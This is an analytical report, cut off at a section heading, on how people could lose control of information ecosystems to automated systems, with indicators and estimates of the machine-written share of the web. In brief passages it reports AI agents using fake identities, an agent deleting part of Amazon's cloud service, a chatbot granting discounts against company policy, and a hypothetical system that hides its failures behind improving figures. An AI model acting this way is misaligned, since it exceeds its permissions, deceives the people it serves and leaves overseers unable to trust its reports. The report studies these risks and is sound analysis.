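# Loss of control over information ecosystems: indicators and timelines

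## What losing control of an information ecosystem would mean

An information ecosystem is the people, organisations and machines that produce, select, carry and read the information a society acts on. It includes newspapers, statistical offices, search engines, stock exchanges and family group chats. For a long time the machines mostly moved or copied what people had written. Now language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text and generate more) write articles and company reports, ranking software chooses what appears on people's screens, and other software reads documents and acts on them before any person has seen them. Loss of control would mean that people could no longer notice, correct or reverse what the ecosystem does. Voters choose governments, and firms set prices and wages, largely on information they cannot check for themselves, so a society that lost control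 would also struggle to fix most of its other problems.

### Four activities

Producing information means making an item of information that did not exist before. A company's quarterly results are an economic example and an opinion poll is a political one. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to replace polls with AI simulations of public opinion, which reportedly lead to larger deviations in the results.

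Selection means choosing which existing items reach which people. A shopping site does this when it ranks kettles for a buyer, and a social media feed does it when it picks the posts a voter sees in the week before an election. Selection can mislead people even when no item is false, because they can't see what the software left out.

Carrying means getting an item from whoever made it to whoever uses it. A telephone line carries words unchanged, but an AI assistant, meaning a chatbot or search feature that answers in its own words instead of listing sources, rewrites what it carries and can introduce errors. In one case that Chin and colleagues collect, Air Canada's chatbot gave customers discounts that went against company policy. A similar error could occur in politics when an assistant tells a resident what a ballot proposal would change.

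Reading means taking in an item and then acting on it or passing it on. Trading programs read prices and place orders based on them, and in the Flash Crash of 2010 ordinary algorithms without AI fell into a feedback loop that briefly crashed the stock market. Governments also use machines to read. Chin and colleagues note that in the Netherlands, AI wrongly flagged benefits applicants as possible fraudsters.

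One product often does several of these things. An assistant answering a question about inflation may read a dozen pages, select three, write a paragraph and deliver it to the user. Counting the activities separately is still useful, because software can do nearly all of one and very little of another, and commentators can easily quote a figure for one as if it covered the rest.

### Domination, influence and loss of control

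People who warn about automated information tend to conflate three claims. The mildest is domination, which means that machines do most of the work in some activity, such as writing new articles or requesting web pages. Another is that machines shape what people believe. The most serious is that people can no longer correct or reverse the result, and only this amounts to loss of control.

Domination is the easiest of these to measure and probably the least informative. Influence is harder to establish because it requires comparing what people believe with what they would otherwise have believed, and even well-proven influence does not show that control has been lost. Editors, preachers and advertisers have always moved opinion, but their audiences could answer back, read a rival paper, or change their minds when events contradicted what they had heard.

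Spam filters dominate the reading and selecting of email without doing much harm. A filter scans every incoming message and selects which ones the recipient will see, usually with nobody watching. Yet it would be odd to say that people have lost control of their email. Rejected messages go to a folder, where recipients can find them and move them back. A sender who gets no reply can telephone. Recognizing a mistake takes no expertise, because recipients know whether they wanted a message, and they can change provider if the mistakes pile up.

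Anyone can correct a single error by an email filter or swap one filter for another, but switching filters off altogether would leave many people with an inbox they could not use. People still control each filter, but they have more or less lost the option of doing without filters. In most of the interesting cases in the wider information ecosystem, people can likewise undo some changes but not others. Calling a change "reversible" therefore requires saying exactly what people could return to, how fast, and what they would have to give up.

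Two changes to the filter would reduce recipients' control without changing the share of the work it does. If it deleted messages without a trace, recipients would stop noticing its errors. If every provider used the same filter, recipients would notice the errors but couldn't escape them by switching providers.

People can also lose control when machines do only a small part of the work. Chin and colleagues give the examples of courts overwhelmed by fake AI-generated evidence and research journals overwhelmed by fake submissions. A court has limited time to test evidence, and a modest number of convincing forgeries could use up that time even if most documents before the court were genuine. People would then lose control without any machine gaining it. A high machine share therefore does not prove that people have lost control, and a low share is only limited evidence that they have kept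 it.

In 2021, on AXRP, a podcast about research on AI risk, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sketched an extreme case of irreversible loss of control. He imagined a society that had delegated its work to something like 100 billion automated employees. People would then have no other way to get the work done, and the system could stop them if they tried to undo the arrangement. Only the second obstacle requires machines that resist, which is a strong assumption. The first could arise much earlier, because it requires only that the alternative has withered. For example, a newspaper that has dismissed its reporters cannot resume reporting the next week, even if its software follows every instruction.

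### Control as the capacity to set and reset goals

Most writers on AI and loss of control have in mind an event in which people fail to constrain an AI system. Chin and colleagues complain that this literature rarely defines control. They define being in control as being able to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and then to achieve them reliably. By this definition, people don't control the sunrise, which happens anyway, or whether they win an honest lottery, which depends on chance.

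On this account, control has four requirements. Whoever is in control must be able to set goals and change them when they fail or stop making sense. There must be a working loop of sensing what is going on, deciding what to do and intervening. The loop must have enough capacity to handle the disturbances it will meet, which the cyberneticist Ross Ashby called requisite variety. A heater too weak for a blizzard, for example, lacks it. Finally, the goals of the parts must be compatible enough with the goals of the whole that pursuing the former doesn't wreck the latter.

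Humanity has no headquarters or written objectives, so Chin and colleagues describe its control as a "collective capacity to set and reset goals". They cite the protection of the ozone layer as an example. People detected that certain industrial gases were thinning the layer, agreed to ban them, and carried out the ban. The layer has gradually been recovering.

An information ecosystem is an unusual thing to lose control of because a society relies on it both for much of what it knows about the world and for working out what it wants. There would have been no ozone treaty without trustworthy measurements, and journals and newspapers to spread them. Chin and colleagues describe humanity's goals as the outcome of billions of people arguing, persuading and imitating one another, through channels that now include recommendation software and generative models. If the ecosystem starts giving people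 inaccurate information, they can in principle fix it as long as they still want accuracy. It is worse if the ecosystem changes what people think is worth knowing, because those who would have to repair it may no longer see a reason to.

On the same view, keeping each machine under control is not enough, because control in one place and at one level is little evidence of control elsewhere. Every company might fully control its own text generator, and be able to switch it off in a second, while nobody could do anything about the combined effect of all the generators on search results.

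In May 2026, Starbucks Korea ran a "Tank Day" promotion for a tumbler on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, with a slogan that many Koreans took as mockery of the country's democracy movement. Chin and colleagues relate that, according to the company's internal investigation, staff had asked a generative AI tool for a line to rhyme with an existing slogan. Seven people took part in a four-stage approval process, but some signed off without opening the attachments, and the offending line was reportedly added later without approval. Although the company had lost control of its own advertising, the Korean public had not lost the ability to notice and respond. A boycott followed, and the chief executive lost his job.

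The definition is so broad that it covers a skidding lorry, and Chin and colleagues accept that loss of control in their sense has been possible for a long time. A forecaster who adopted it without restriction could declare the forecast fulfilled at any time. To be usable, the definition needs to specify a group of people, a level at which they have lost control, and a minimum duration.

People can lose control of public discourse even if they never controlled it well, because poor control is different from none. The test is whether they can still find and fix errors about as well as they used to, however well that was. This answers the opposite objection, that nobody ever controlled public discourse and so nobody can lose control of it. The objection has some force as a warning against nostalgia, since propaganda and rumour are old and plenty of false stories from the age of print were never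 corrected.

### Where the worry came from

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, March 2019) introduced the modern form of the worry, and set out to replace the picture of a malicious machine that takes its makers by surprise. Christiano argued that machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so it favours goals that are easy to measure, such as persuading people, over goals that are hard to measure, such as informing them. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many approaches and keep whatever works, but this method fails for someone who wants to help Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice, because no quick signal shows success. He expected human reasoning to lose ground slowly because of this imbalance.

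The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo focused on persuasion. *Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020) lists kinds of software that might sway people well before any machine matches human intelligence, including feeds, chatbots and "coaches" that advise a human persuader. Kokotajlo labelled the post speculation. He expected defences to improve too, so that collective reasoning would deteriorate somewhat but not massively. He argued that even a modest deterioration matters because it makes a society worse at noticing and solving every other problem.

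Elizabeth Seger and colleagues wrote about this subject in 2020 using the term "epistemic security", which counts a society's means of knowing things among the assets it has to protect. Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone included it in their 2022 survey of the potential long-term impacts of AI. From a long-term perspective, the main question is whether the loss would be permanent, because a bad decade for public knowledge and a permanent decline call for quite different responses.

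### Sudden and gradual loss

Christiano described two ways of losing control, which he called a whimper and a bang. In the bang, societies depend so heavily on automated systems that they could not recover if many failed at once. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack sets off a cascade of failures, and systems that had behaved well while good behaviour was rewarded stop doing so. In the equivalent for an information ecosystem, machines or people using them would seize the main channels within hours or days.

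A sudden loss of control is at least easy to notice. Chin and colleagues describe a small, recoverable failure in December 2025, when an AI agent deleted and rewrote part of Amazon's cloud service and caused an outage of more than 13 hours, which customers could notice without any research.

In the whimper scenario, people may never agree that things have gone wrong. Christiano supposed that most people would get richer for a while, that thoughtful observers would disagree about whether things were bad, and that the forces at work would look much like ordinary corporate lobbying. Each step in handing work over to AI can be sensible on its own. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, add that pressures in the economy, culture and the state may reinforce one another, so that people fail to coordinate even if they see the trend.

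A further difficulty with information is that people would learn of the trouble through the ecosystem that was failing. One of Christiano's examples is law enforcement that aims to reduce complaints and increase people's sense of security. It does this at first by preventing crime, and later by suppressing complaints and hiding its failures. The reported figures improve throughout, so a government that relied on them would conclude that all was well.

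This is why gradual loss calls for indicators, which are quantities that someone can measure repeatedly and that would change if control were being lost. General unease is a poor substitute. Christiano expected widespread unease in his scenario, along with popular demands for reform that would mostly fail to address the problem. The better indicators use evidence that does not pass through the systems under suspicion, such as a sample of documents that people check by hand, or a timed exercise in which an office works with the software switched off.

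Measurement also has to start early. Kokotajlo dates a takeover to the point after which it is too late to reduce the risk, which could come years before any visible harm. In 2020, he raised the possibility that a gradual loss of control had already begun. Researchers cannot now check this for any quantity that nobody was recording at the time.

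## How automated systems could take over, and what each route would show

Choosing what to measure requires some idea of how people would lose control. Six routes seem worth watching. Each is a chain of steps, and the early steps generally have better evidence than the later ones. The routes can also occur at the same time and reinforce one another.

### Cheap text

Publishers, marketers and spammers can use a language model to draft an article for a tiny fraction of what a writer costs. Machines already write something like half of new online articles, so there is little doubt that the volume of text will grow. If people's reading time does not grow to match, human work could become hard to find. That effect is less certain, because people mostly read what a search engine, a feed or a friend shows them. The production share (the fraction of items that machines wrote) can therefore rise a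 long way without much change in the exposure share (the fraction of what people actually see that machines wrote or, on a broader count, chose).

So far, search engines and AI assistants still seem to select mostly human-written articles. Graphite, a company that works on search rankings, found that machines had written only 14% of the articles ranking in Google search and 18% of those that ChatGPT and Perplexity drew on, according to an article from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026). The search figure may be low partly because results can include articles older than ChatGPT. Even so, the figures suggest that human work is not vanishing from view.

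Filtering might get harder as machine-written pages improve. *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026) describes a decline in two stages. First, competent machine-written pages crowd out the variety of sources in search results, and then low-quality or hostile material gets in. In the paper's experiments with hostile material, an older keyword-matching method let through about 19% of the harmful content, while rankers built on language models suppressed it better. But relying on these rankers means letting machines do more of the selecting, as people already do to keep junk out of their email.

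Cheap text probably does most damage where somebody has a duty to read everything that arrives, as courts and journals do.

### Lost income

When an assistant answers a question in its own words, the reader has less reason to open the pages it drew on. Publishers that rely on advertising, or on turning visitors into subscribers, then earn less, employ fewer reporters and publish less original work. Eventually the assistants' answers would get worse too, because they depend on facts that reporters gather, for example by attending council meetings.

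Publishers have lost visits, but each later step in the argument is less certain. A publisher may be able to make up for lost income by raising subscription prices or licensing its archive to an AI company. A fall in advertising income would also hurt local newspapers, which often depend on page views, much more than statistical offices, universities and courts, which do not. Newspapers were cutting staff long before AI assistants existed, so a fall in the number of reporters is weak evidence by itself that AI is responsible. It would be stronger evidence if publishers that relied heavily on search cut their newsrooms faster than similar publishers that did not.

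The decline could also start before the money runs out. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and individuals stop investing in human skills that they expect machines to replace, and so help bring about the replacement. A newspaper that doubts it will need reporters in ten years has little reason to train any now, and a student who shares the doubt will study something else. Kulveit and colleagues argue for this effect but don't measure it. Still, it is a reason to track trainee posts as well as redundancies.

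### A preference for machine-written text

If software that selects text picked machine-written items more often than equally good human-written ones, people who write their own text would lose readers, customers or jobs. Many would then turn to a language model to compete.

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, tested for such a pattern in search and named it source bias. They had the language model Llama 2 rewrite 5,183 scientific abstracts and 109,739 Wikipedia passages, all written by humans. The rewrites kept nearly the same meaning. In blind checks of 50 pairs from each collection, annotators found the original and the rewrite equally relevant to a search query in all or nearly all cases. Dai and colleagues then mixed the originals with the rewrites, ran queries on the mixture and recorded which version ranked higher.

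Neural retrievers, which match queries to documents by meaning instead of by shared words, favoured the machine versions. With a retriever called ANCE, a relevant document came first in its human version for 15.3% of the queries about scientific abstracts, and in its machine version for 24.7%. Dai and colleagues divide the difference between two such scores by their average, so that a negative result means a lean towards machine text:

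relative difference = (15.3 − 24.7) / 20.0 = −47%

Across four retrievers and both collections, the figure for the top result ranged from −7% to −52%. Two older keyword methods favoured the human versions by 17% to 71%, although one of them showed no bias at the top of the list when ChatGPT did the rewriting. Many search systems use a second model to reorder their first results, and the bias was worse at that stage, reaching −67%.

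These numbers overstate what would happen on the real web. ANCE's −47% shrinks to −14% when the score covers the first five results, probably because the twins often rank close together and the software is choosing between near-ties. Few real web pages have a twin, and a bias that decides near-ties might not outweigh differences in accuracy, relevance and reputation.

The cause of source bias is also disputed. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) attributes it to retrievers overrating text with low perplexity, meaning it is predictable to a language model, as machine-written text tends to be. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced the bias but traced it to training. The original experiment used only retrievers trained on MS MARCO, a standard collection of queries paired with passages marked as relevant. Before this training, a retriever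 called Contriever favoured human text by 20% on the abstracts and 18% on Wikipedia; afterwards, it favoured machine-written text by 26% and 23%. Xion and Nejdl also found that perplexity measured inside the retrievers themselves predicted relevance hardly better than chance.

Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, reached a similar conclusion after testing 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favoured machine text on every dataset, though not always by a statistically significant margin. General-purpose and unsupervised models gave mixed results. They argue that passages people mark as relevant also tend to be fluent and specific, so retrievers learn to reward those qualities, which are common in machine-written text. However, the measured link was weak, with a correlation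 between perplexity and retrieval scores never stronger than −0.033 across about 57.6 million query-document pairs.

If training causes the bias, engineers can reduce it. Huang and colleagues did so in two ways, by balancing the training examples and by removing the component responsible for it from the retriever's internal representation of a text. But Xion and Nejdl found that training on machine-written text makes retrievers strongly favour such text, so the bias could grow without anyone intending it as more of that text enters training collections. The bias looks fairly easy to correct, provided that someone keeps measuring it.

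*AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested choices beyond search that people might delegate to an assistant. Five language models wrote descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. The same models then chose between each machine description and a human one for the same item, with every pair presented in both orders. When GPT-4 wrote the descriptions, the models picked the machine-described product 89% of the time, compared with 36% for human judges. The gap was smaller for papers (78% against 61%) and films (70% against 58%), and it disappeared for films when the older GPT-3.5 wrote the descriptions.

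The human judges were there to rule out the possibility that the machine text was simply better, but their choices do so convincingly only for products. For papers and films, people also picked GPT-4's version more than half the time, so some of the models' preference may reflect better writing. There were only 13 judges, all research assistants rather than real customers. The models tested are also old, and current ones may behave differently.

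*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) rebuilt the results from 21,828 individual choices and confirmed the main finding. It also tested whether models favour their own text over that of other models. On average, they picked it 1.9 percentage points more often than the general pattern would predict. That difference is within the range of chance, and the data would almost certainly have revealed an effect of five points. The models' choices were also erratic, with the order of the texts alone deciding the outcome for a median of 40% of items in the runs that recorded it.

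A preference for machine-written text threatens human control more if all models share it than if each model favours its own prose. If each favoured its own, a seller who lost out with one assistant might do well with another, and the biases would partly cancel. If all models share the preference, switching assistants does not avoid the bias. Laurito and colleagues call the cost of using a language model to avoid this discrimination a "gate tax". Graphite's figures for live search suggest that this cost is not yet high for articles, but they do not cover the choice of products, suppliers or job applicants.

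### Recycled output

Language models can take in their own output in two ways. Developers may train new models on text that older models wrote, or an assistant may look up machine-written pages while writing an answer.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) drew wide attention to the training loop in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They define model collapse as a degenerative process in which each generation's output pollutes the training data of the next. Early in the process, models lose the rare cases in the original data (its tails). Later they converge on a narrow range of output that hardly resembles the original data.

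Sampling alone can erase rare facts when each model trains on the previous model's output. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 carries a rare fact, and a model reproduces these frequencies perfectly. If it writes 1,000 sentences, the chance that none carries the fact is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. The next model cannot learn a fact that is missing from its data, so each loss is permanent, and with enough repetitions only one sentence survives. Real models add further errors because they cannot represent the data exactly and their training is imperfect. Shumailov and colleagues similarly proved that when a bell curve is repeatedly refitted to a fixed number of its own samples, its spread shrinks to zero.

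Researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text and then on successive generations of its own output. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the fifth-generation model produced text about something translated into more than 100 languages. But performance fell only slightly when they kept a random 10% of the original data in every round.

The weakness in the argument, as that last result suggests, is that the proofs assume each generation learns only from the previous one's output, whereas developers can keep their old data. In 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied that collapse does not follow if generated text accumulates alongside the original human text instead of replacing it. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) states that the two cases can differ sharply, but cites later work showing that even accumulation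 prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions.

Most research since then has been about how much real data is enough to prevent collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites one study in which errors level off when developers accumulate data and train on a sample of it, and another in which collapse persists even when real and generated data are mixed. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), the output of diffusion models, which are common in image generation, stayed stable when 90% of each round's data was fresh and real. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that collapse typically appears within a few generations when fresh data is too scarce. *ForTIFAI* (2025) probably comes closest to conditions on the web, because real data keeps arriving but makes up a shrinking share of the total. It measures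 how many rounds pass before performance falls below a threshold.

The disagreement is therefore more about which mixture developers use than about whether collapse can happen, and developers may not know the mixture themselves. *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that the earlier studies describe collapse but give no way to tell whether an unlabelled collection of text is contaminated. Text archived before 2022 is a fairly safe source, but it doesn't cover later events.

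Retrieval could cause trouble sooner, because no one has to train a new model first. *RAG Collapse* (2026) found in simulations that answers collapsed when a model retrieved articles it had written itself, and that even one such article could be enough. It is still unclear whether countermeasures would work in practice. Undoing the damage should be easier than retraining a model, because an operator who can identify the page responsible can remove it from the index.

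### Delegation under competition

An organisation may automate its reading and writing because its rivals have done so. Suppose one of two firms bidding for public contracts starts using a language model and submits ten times as many bids, so the other does the same. The contracting office can't read them all and buys software to score them. The firms then start writing for the software, and decisions about public money come to depend on bids that one automated system writes and another scores.

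Kulveit and colleagues describe the incentives behind such stories. Firms that insist on close human oversight may lose to firms that give it up. Software can be copied in moments, while training a human expert takes years. Employers also pay taxes and social contributions on human workers and must obey labour law, with few comparable obligations for machines. States' incentives include rivalry with other states, cheaper administration, and automated officials that never build an independent power base or refuse an order on grounds of conscience.

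The argument is plausible, but Kulveit and colleagues support it with reasoning, not measurements of how fast delegation is happening. Competition also gives organisations a reason to avoid mistakes. A law firm that files invented precedents loses clients, and an insurer whose software misreads claims loses money, so some organisations may do better by keeping human readers. This protection is weakest where errors take years to discover or harm people who cannot go elsewhere, such as benefits claimants.

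### Agents acting unasked

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks over many steps, often with access to email, websites or social media. An agent might post, open accounts or contact people without being told to, perhaps because this helps with its assigned task. In August 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that AI agents had used fake identities. Incidents like this show that agents can enter an information channel under false pretences, but they are a long way from loss of control. For that, agents would have to operate on such a scale, or so discreetly, that people could no longer trace and remove what they had done. The number of known incidents is hard to interpret because it rises when investigators look harder.

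### Signs of each route

The early signs in this table mostly concern domination. The late ones concern loss of control, and would therefore justify much more alarm.

| Route | Early sign | Late sign | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap text | Machine-written items make up a growing share of what people see, as well as of what is new | People who look for a human-written source on an ordinary subject regularly fail to find one | The production share rises for years while the exposure share stays flat |
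| Lost income | Publishers that depend on search cut trainee posts faster than other publishers | Whole towns or subjects have no reporter, and assistants have no original account to summarise | Visits fall but the amount of original reporting holds steady |
| Preference for machine text | Current models pick the machine-written twin more often than human judges do | Sellers and applicants who write for themselves lose out in real markets, whichever assistant the buyer uses | New models pick human and machine twins about as often as people do |
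| Recycled output | Answers to the same question become more alike and leave out rare facts | New models predict human text from before 2022 less well than their predecessors did | Models retain rare facts although their training data contains more machine text |
| Delegation | Offices buy software to cope with volume and stop training staff to do the same work | Offices cannot do the work in a useful time with the software switched off | Organisations that keep human readers hold their own against rivals |
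| Agents acting unasked | Investigators confirm scattered cases on public platforms | Operators cannot trace or remove the accounts before they affect decisions | Confirmed cases stay rare while both the use of agents and the effort to detect them grow |

Some observations fit several routes. For example, assistants' answers could become more alike because they recycle AI output, or equally because fewer reporters are producing original work. To find out which, researchers would have to check whether the facts missing from the answers still existed somewhere on the web.

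### How to choose an indicator

Many of the available figures, such as the number of machine-written articles, measure only volume. Indicators of control include the time a newspaper takes to correct a false claim made by its own software and the proportion of such errors that readers catch.

Figures from before 2022 are a very useful baseline because ChatGPT appeared in November of that year. Researchers can also use older text to test detectors, the programs that estimate whether a language model wrote something, since nearly everything a detector flags in an article from 2019 is a mistake.

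People will also game an indicator once it matters to them. If regulators counted the decisions that a human had approved, companies would have a human approve everything. As the Starbucks Korea case showed, people can sign off on material they have not opened. Indicators that require someone to complete a task, such as finding an error planted in a document, are harder to fake.

Companies that sell detectors benefit from alarm, while companies that sell assistants benefit from reassurance. Graphite works on search rankings, so it has a commercial interest in how its clients regard machine-written articles. Żatuchin is affiliated with a company called Rankfor.AI as well as with a university. Such interests make open data more important, though they don't make a figure wrong. Żatuchin released his extracted counts and analysis script, so others can check his work.

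Finally, someone has to keep publishing the figure using the same method. Graphite used two detectors in its first study of new articles and three in its second, so a small difference between their results may come from the method. Tests on commercial models have a similar problem, because a company can withdraw a model at any time. Continuity is probably the most important of these requirements for a dated forecast, because nobody can settle the forecast if the series has stopped.

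### The metrics in *Gradual Disempowerment*

Kulveit and colleagues propose metrics for the economy, culture and politics, but concede that many of these systems have no external reference point for judging how well they serve people.

The first proposed economic indicator is labour's share of national income. In the United States it has stayed near 60% for over a century, which provides an excellent baseline, and official statisticians will presumably keep publishing it. But it could fall because of warehouse robots, and it measures almost nothing about information. Another proposed indicator, a separate AI share of GDP, has no historical data and would require statisticians to decide how much of a firm's output to attribute to its software. The fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems is a much more direct measure of control, but companies could manipulate it by having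 a person sign off on those decisions. The scale of unsupervised AI spending looks more practical to track because payments leave records, although someone would have to define "unsupervised".

One proposed measure for culture is how much *widely consumed* content people create and how much AI creates. This tracks exposure better than counting everything online, but it leaves open how to classify text that a person wrote and a model edited. Another proposal is to track how common and how deep relationships between people and AI systems become, though there is little history before 2022. Tests of whether models can write persuasive prose or invent ideologies are useful for measuring what models could do, rather than what they have done.

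The difficulty is clearest in the political metrics. Anyone can calculate the complexity of legislation from old statute books, but laws can grow more complicated for many reasons, and an assistant that explained them well might leave citizens better informed. How effectively democratic mechanisms influence outcomes is close to what control means, but there is no agreed way to measure it. The metrics with the longest histories tend to measure control least directly, so a forecaster would do better to pair a metric that has a long history with one that is closer to control than to look for a single metric with both qualities.

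Kulveit and colleagues also recommend watching where one kind of power is converted into another, such as in lobbying and financial regulation. They leave open how to tell helpful assistance from a loss of human influence. For example, two lawyers may both have an AI assistant draft every contract, but one reads each clause and the other only signs. The assistant's share of the writing is the same for both, so measuring it would miss the difference. A better test would be to put a deliberate error in a draft and see whether the lawyer catches it.

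## Measuring how much text machines write

Studies published in 2026 put the machine-written share of online text at 10% to 50%. Most of these figures can be right at the same time because the researchers counted different things. Some looked at new articles and others at every page a crawler could reach, and they differed on how to classify text that a person wrote and a language model then polished. Readers need some knowledge of the methods to tell which disagreements are real.

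### From flagged pages to an estimate

Researchers choose a population, such as English articles published in a given quarter, and draw a random sample from it. They run a detector on each text and count how many it flags as machine-written. They should then correct the count for the detector's mistakes and say how uncertain the result is, though some well-known studies skip these steps.

Nobody has a list of everything on the web, so most studies sample from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that takes a snapshot of public web pages about once a month. Its crawler cannot enter apps or pages behind a login, and some sites block it. The archive therefore leaves out many major social media platforms, so the figures describe websites and are of almost no use for estimating how many posts and comments machines write.

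Detectors make two kinds of mistake. The false positive rate, *f*, is the share of human-written texts that a detector wrongly flags. The sensitivity, *s*, is the share of AI-generated texts that it correctly flags. If *p* is the true share of AI-generated texts, the flagged share, *r*, consists of the AI-generated texts that the detector catches plus the human-written texts that it flags by mistake:

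r = p × s + (1 − p) × f

Solving for *p* gives the correction:

p = (r − f) / (s − f)

The correction hardly matters for a good detector in a population with plenty of machine-written text. In Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, published in May 2026, detectors flagged about 50% of recent articles. One of them, made by a company called Pangram, wrongly flagged 1.84% of articles from before ChatGPT and caught 98.6% of the articles that Graphite generated as a test. With those error rates:

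p = (50 − 1.84) / (98.6 − 1.84) = 49.8%

It matters much more for a weak detector looking for something rare. Suppose a detector flags 10% of texts, with a false positive rate of 5% and a sensitivity of 70%:

p = (10 − 5) / (70 − 5) = 7.7%

Nearly half of the flagged texts are then human-written. The estimate also depends heavily on the false positive rate. The true share of machine-written text would be 11.8% if that rate were 2%, and 3.2% if it were 8%.

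Researchers can measure a detector's false positive rate fairly well by running it on pages from before ChatGPT. Sensitivity is harder to measure because publishers rarely label their machine-written pages. Researchers usually have to generate test articles themselves, and their prompts and models may differ from those that publishers use. They can avoid this problem by assuming that the detector catches every machine-written page, which gives the lowest possible value of *p*. Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) treated their results as a lower bound of this kind in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*. They set their detectors to a false positive rate of 1% on older articles and flagged over 5% of new English ones. Setting *s* to 100% in the formula gives a true share of at least 4%.

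Sampling error adds some uncertainty too. Graphite's sample averages roughly 3,000 articles a quarter since ChatGPT's launch, which gives a margin of error of nearly two percentage points either way. Its figures of 49.6% for early 2025, 50.9% for late 2025 and 49.9% for early 2026 are therefore statistically indistinguishable.

### New articles and the whole web

The biggest source of confusion is the difference between stock and flow. The flow is what people and machines publish in a given period, and the stock is everything online at a given date. If the web is full of pages from 2015, machine-written text can be a small share of the stock even if machines write most new pages.

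Graphite estimated what share of newly published articles are machine-written. Its researchers took 55,400 English articles from Common Crawl, dated between January 2020 and March 2026, and ran three AI detectors on them. They counted an article as machine-written if AI-generated or AI-assisted passages outweighed human ones. One detector only classifies whole articles, so for that one they counted "mixed" articles as machine-written. The share reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's launch and 48% within two, and has stayed near 50% since early 2025. The researchers suspect that it levelled off because publishers found that such articles do badly in search.

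The sample probably leans towards publishers who care about search. To qualify, a page needed at least 100 words, a publication date and a hidden label in its code that search engines use to identify articles. Publishers who add such labels probably also have the most reason to produce articles in bulk. The 50% figure is a good estimate for this kind of article, but not for local club pages or product manuals.

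Two other studies also come closer to measuring a flow, but they count websites. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled English-language sites for each month from August 2022 to May 2025, using the Internet Archive, which keeps old copies of web pages. By the end of that period, about 35% of new sites were fully or partly AI-generated, according to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*. The study also tested six popular beliefs about what AI text does to the web, and only two held up: that online writing is becoming narrower in meaning and more positive.

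*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) used a stricter test, counting only sites whose prose was *mostly* machine-written, with little human input. It judged each site on 15 pages, excluding pages that were short, repetitive or mainly lists. Judging a whole site allows a detector's occasional mistakes to cancel out, and in tests the method wrongly flagged only 0.12% of human-written sites. Among sites that first appeared in the study's Common Crawl sample in early 2026, 20.9% were mostly machine-written, nearly three times the 7.3% found across all the sites sampled from 2020 onwards.

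In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study of existing web pages, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 10,000 English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots. They found signs of AI writing or substantial AI editing on 10% of pages in July 2026. The figure was 35% among pages dated after ChatGPT's launch. Only 10% to 15% of pages carry a readable date, and Pew warns that these are not a random subset of the web.

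*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most ambitious estimate of the share of existing web pages that contain AI-generated or AI-edited text. It uses 5.1 million pages in all languages, sampled from 71 snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. Its statistical model estimates this share and the detectors' error rates together, using pages from before 2022 to gauge false positives. The estimated share was about 24% in August 2026. If the model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the true figure is between 22.9% and 24.4%. The estimated share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

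| Study | What it counts | Latest figure | Text edited by AI | Correction for detector errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphite | New English articles | 50%, early 2026 | Counts if AI passages outweigh human ones | Barely changes the result |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites | 35%, mid-2025 | Counts | None |
| He and Govindan | English websites first archived in early 2026, with at least 15 pages of prose | 20.9% | Does not count | None, but offered as a lower bound |
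| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages | 10%, July 2026 | Counts if substantial | None |
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with at least 500 characters of main text, in any language | 24%, August 2026 | Counts | For both kinds of error |

The match between the two figures of 35% is partly luck, although Pew Research Center presents them as comparable. One figure is for new websites in mid-2025, while the other is for individual pages published since November 2022 and still online in July 2026. Both studies also relied on Pangram's software, so they would share its mistakes and are not fully independent confirmation of each other.

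The flow has been flat since early 2025, but the stock keeps rising and will do so for years even if the flow stays flat. Suppose a fifth of the archive's pages turn over each year, and machines write half of the replacements. A stock that starts out 11% machine-written, roughly where Visokay and colleagues' estimates put it in January 2025, would gain about eight points in the first year and six in the second. It would keep rising towards 50%, more slowly each year.

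The flat flow does not explain why growth in the stock has nearly doubled. One possibility is that other kinds of page, such as company sites and product descriptions, are now going through what articles went through in 2023. Another is that people are publishing more, so pages turn over faster. A third is that some of the acceleration is measurement error. Growth on pages that mix English with another language rose from 2.7 points a year to 9.2, a bigger acceleration than Visokay and colleagues found for pages only in English or with no English. On these mixed pages, their main detector wrongly flagged 28.5% of the material from before 2022. The model corrects for this, but such a large correction leaves a lot of room for error, so I would not base a forecast on the acceleration alone.

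### Why two studies of one archive disagree

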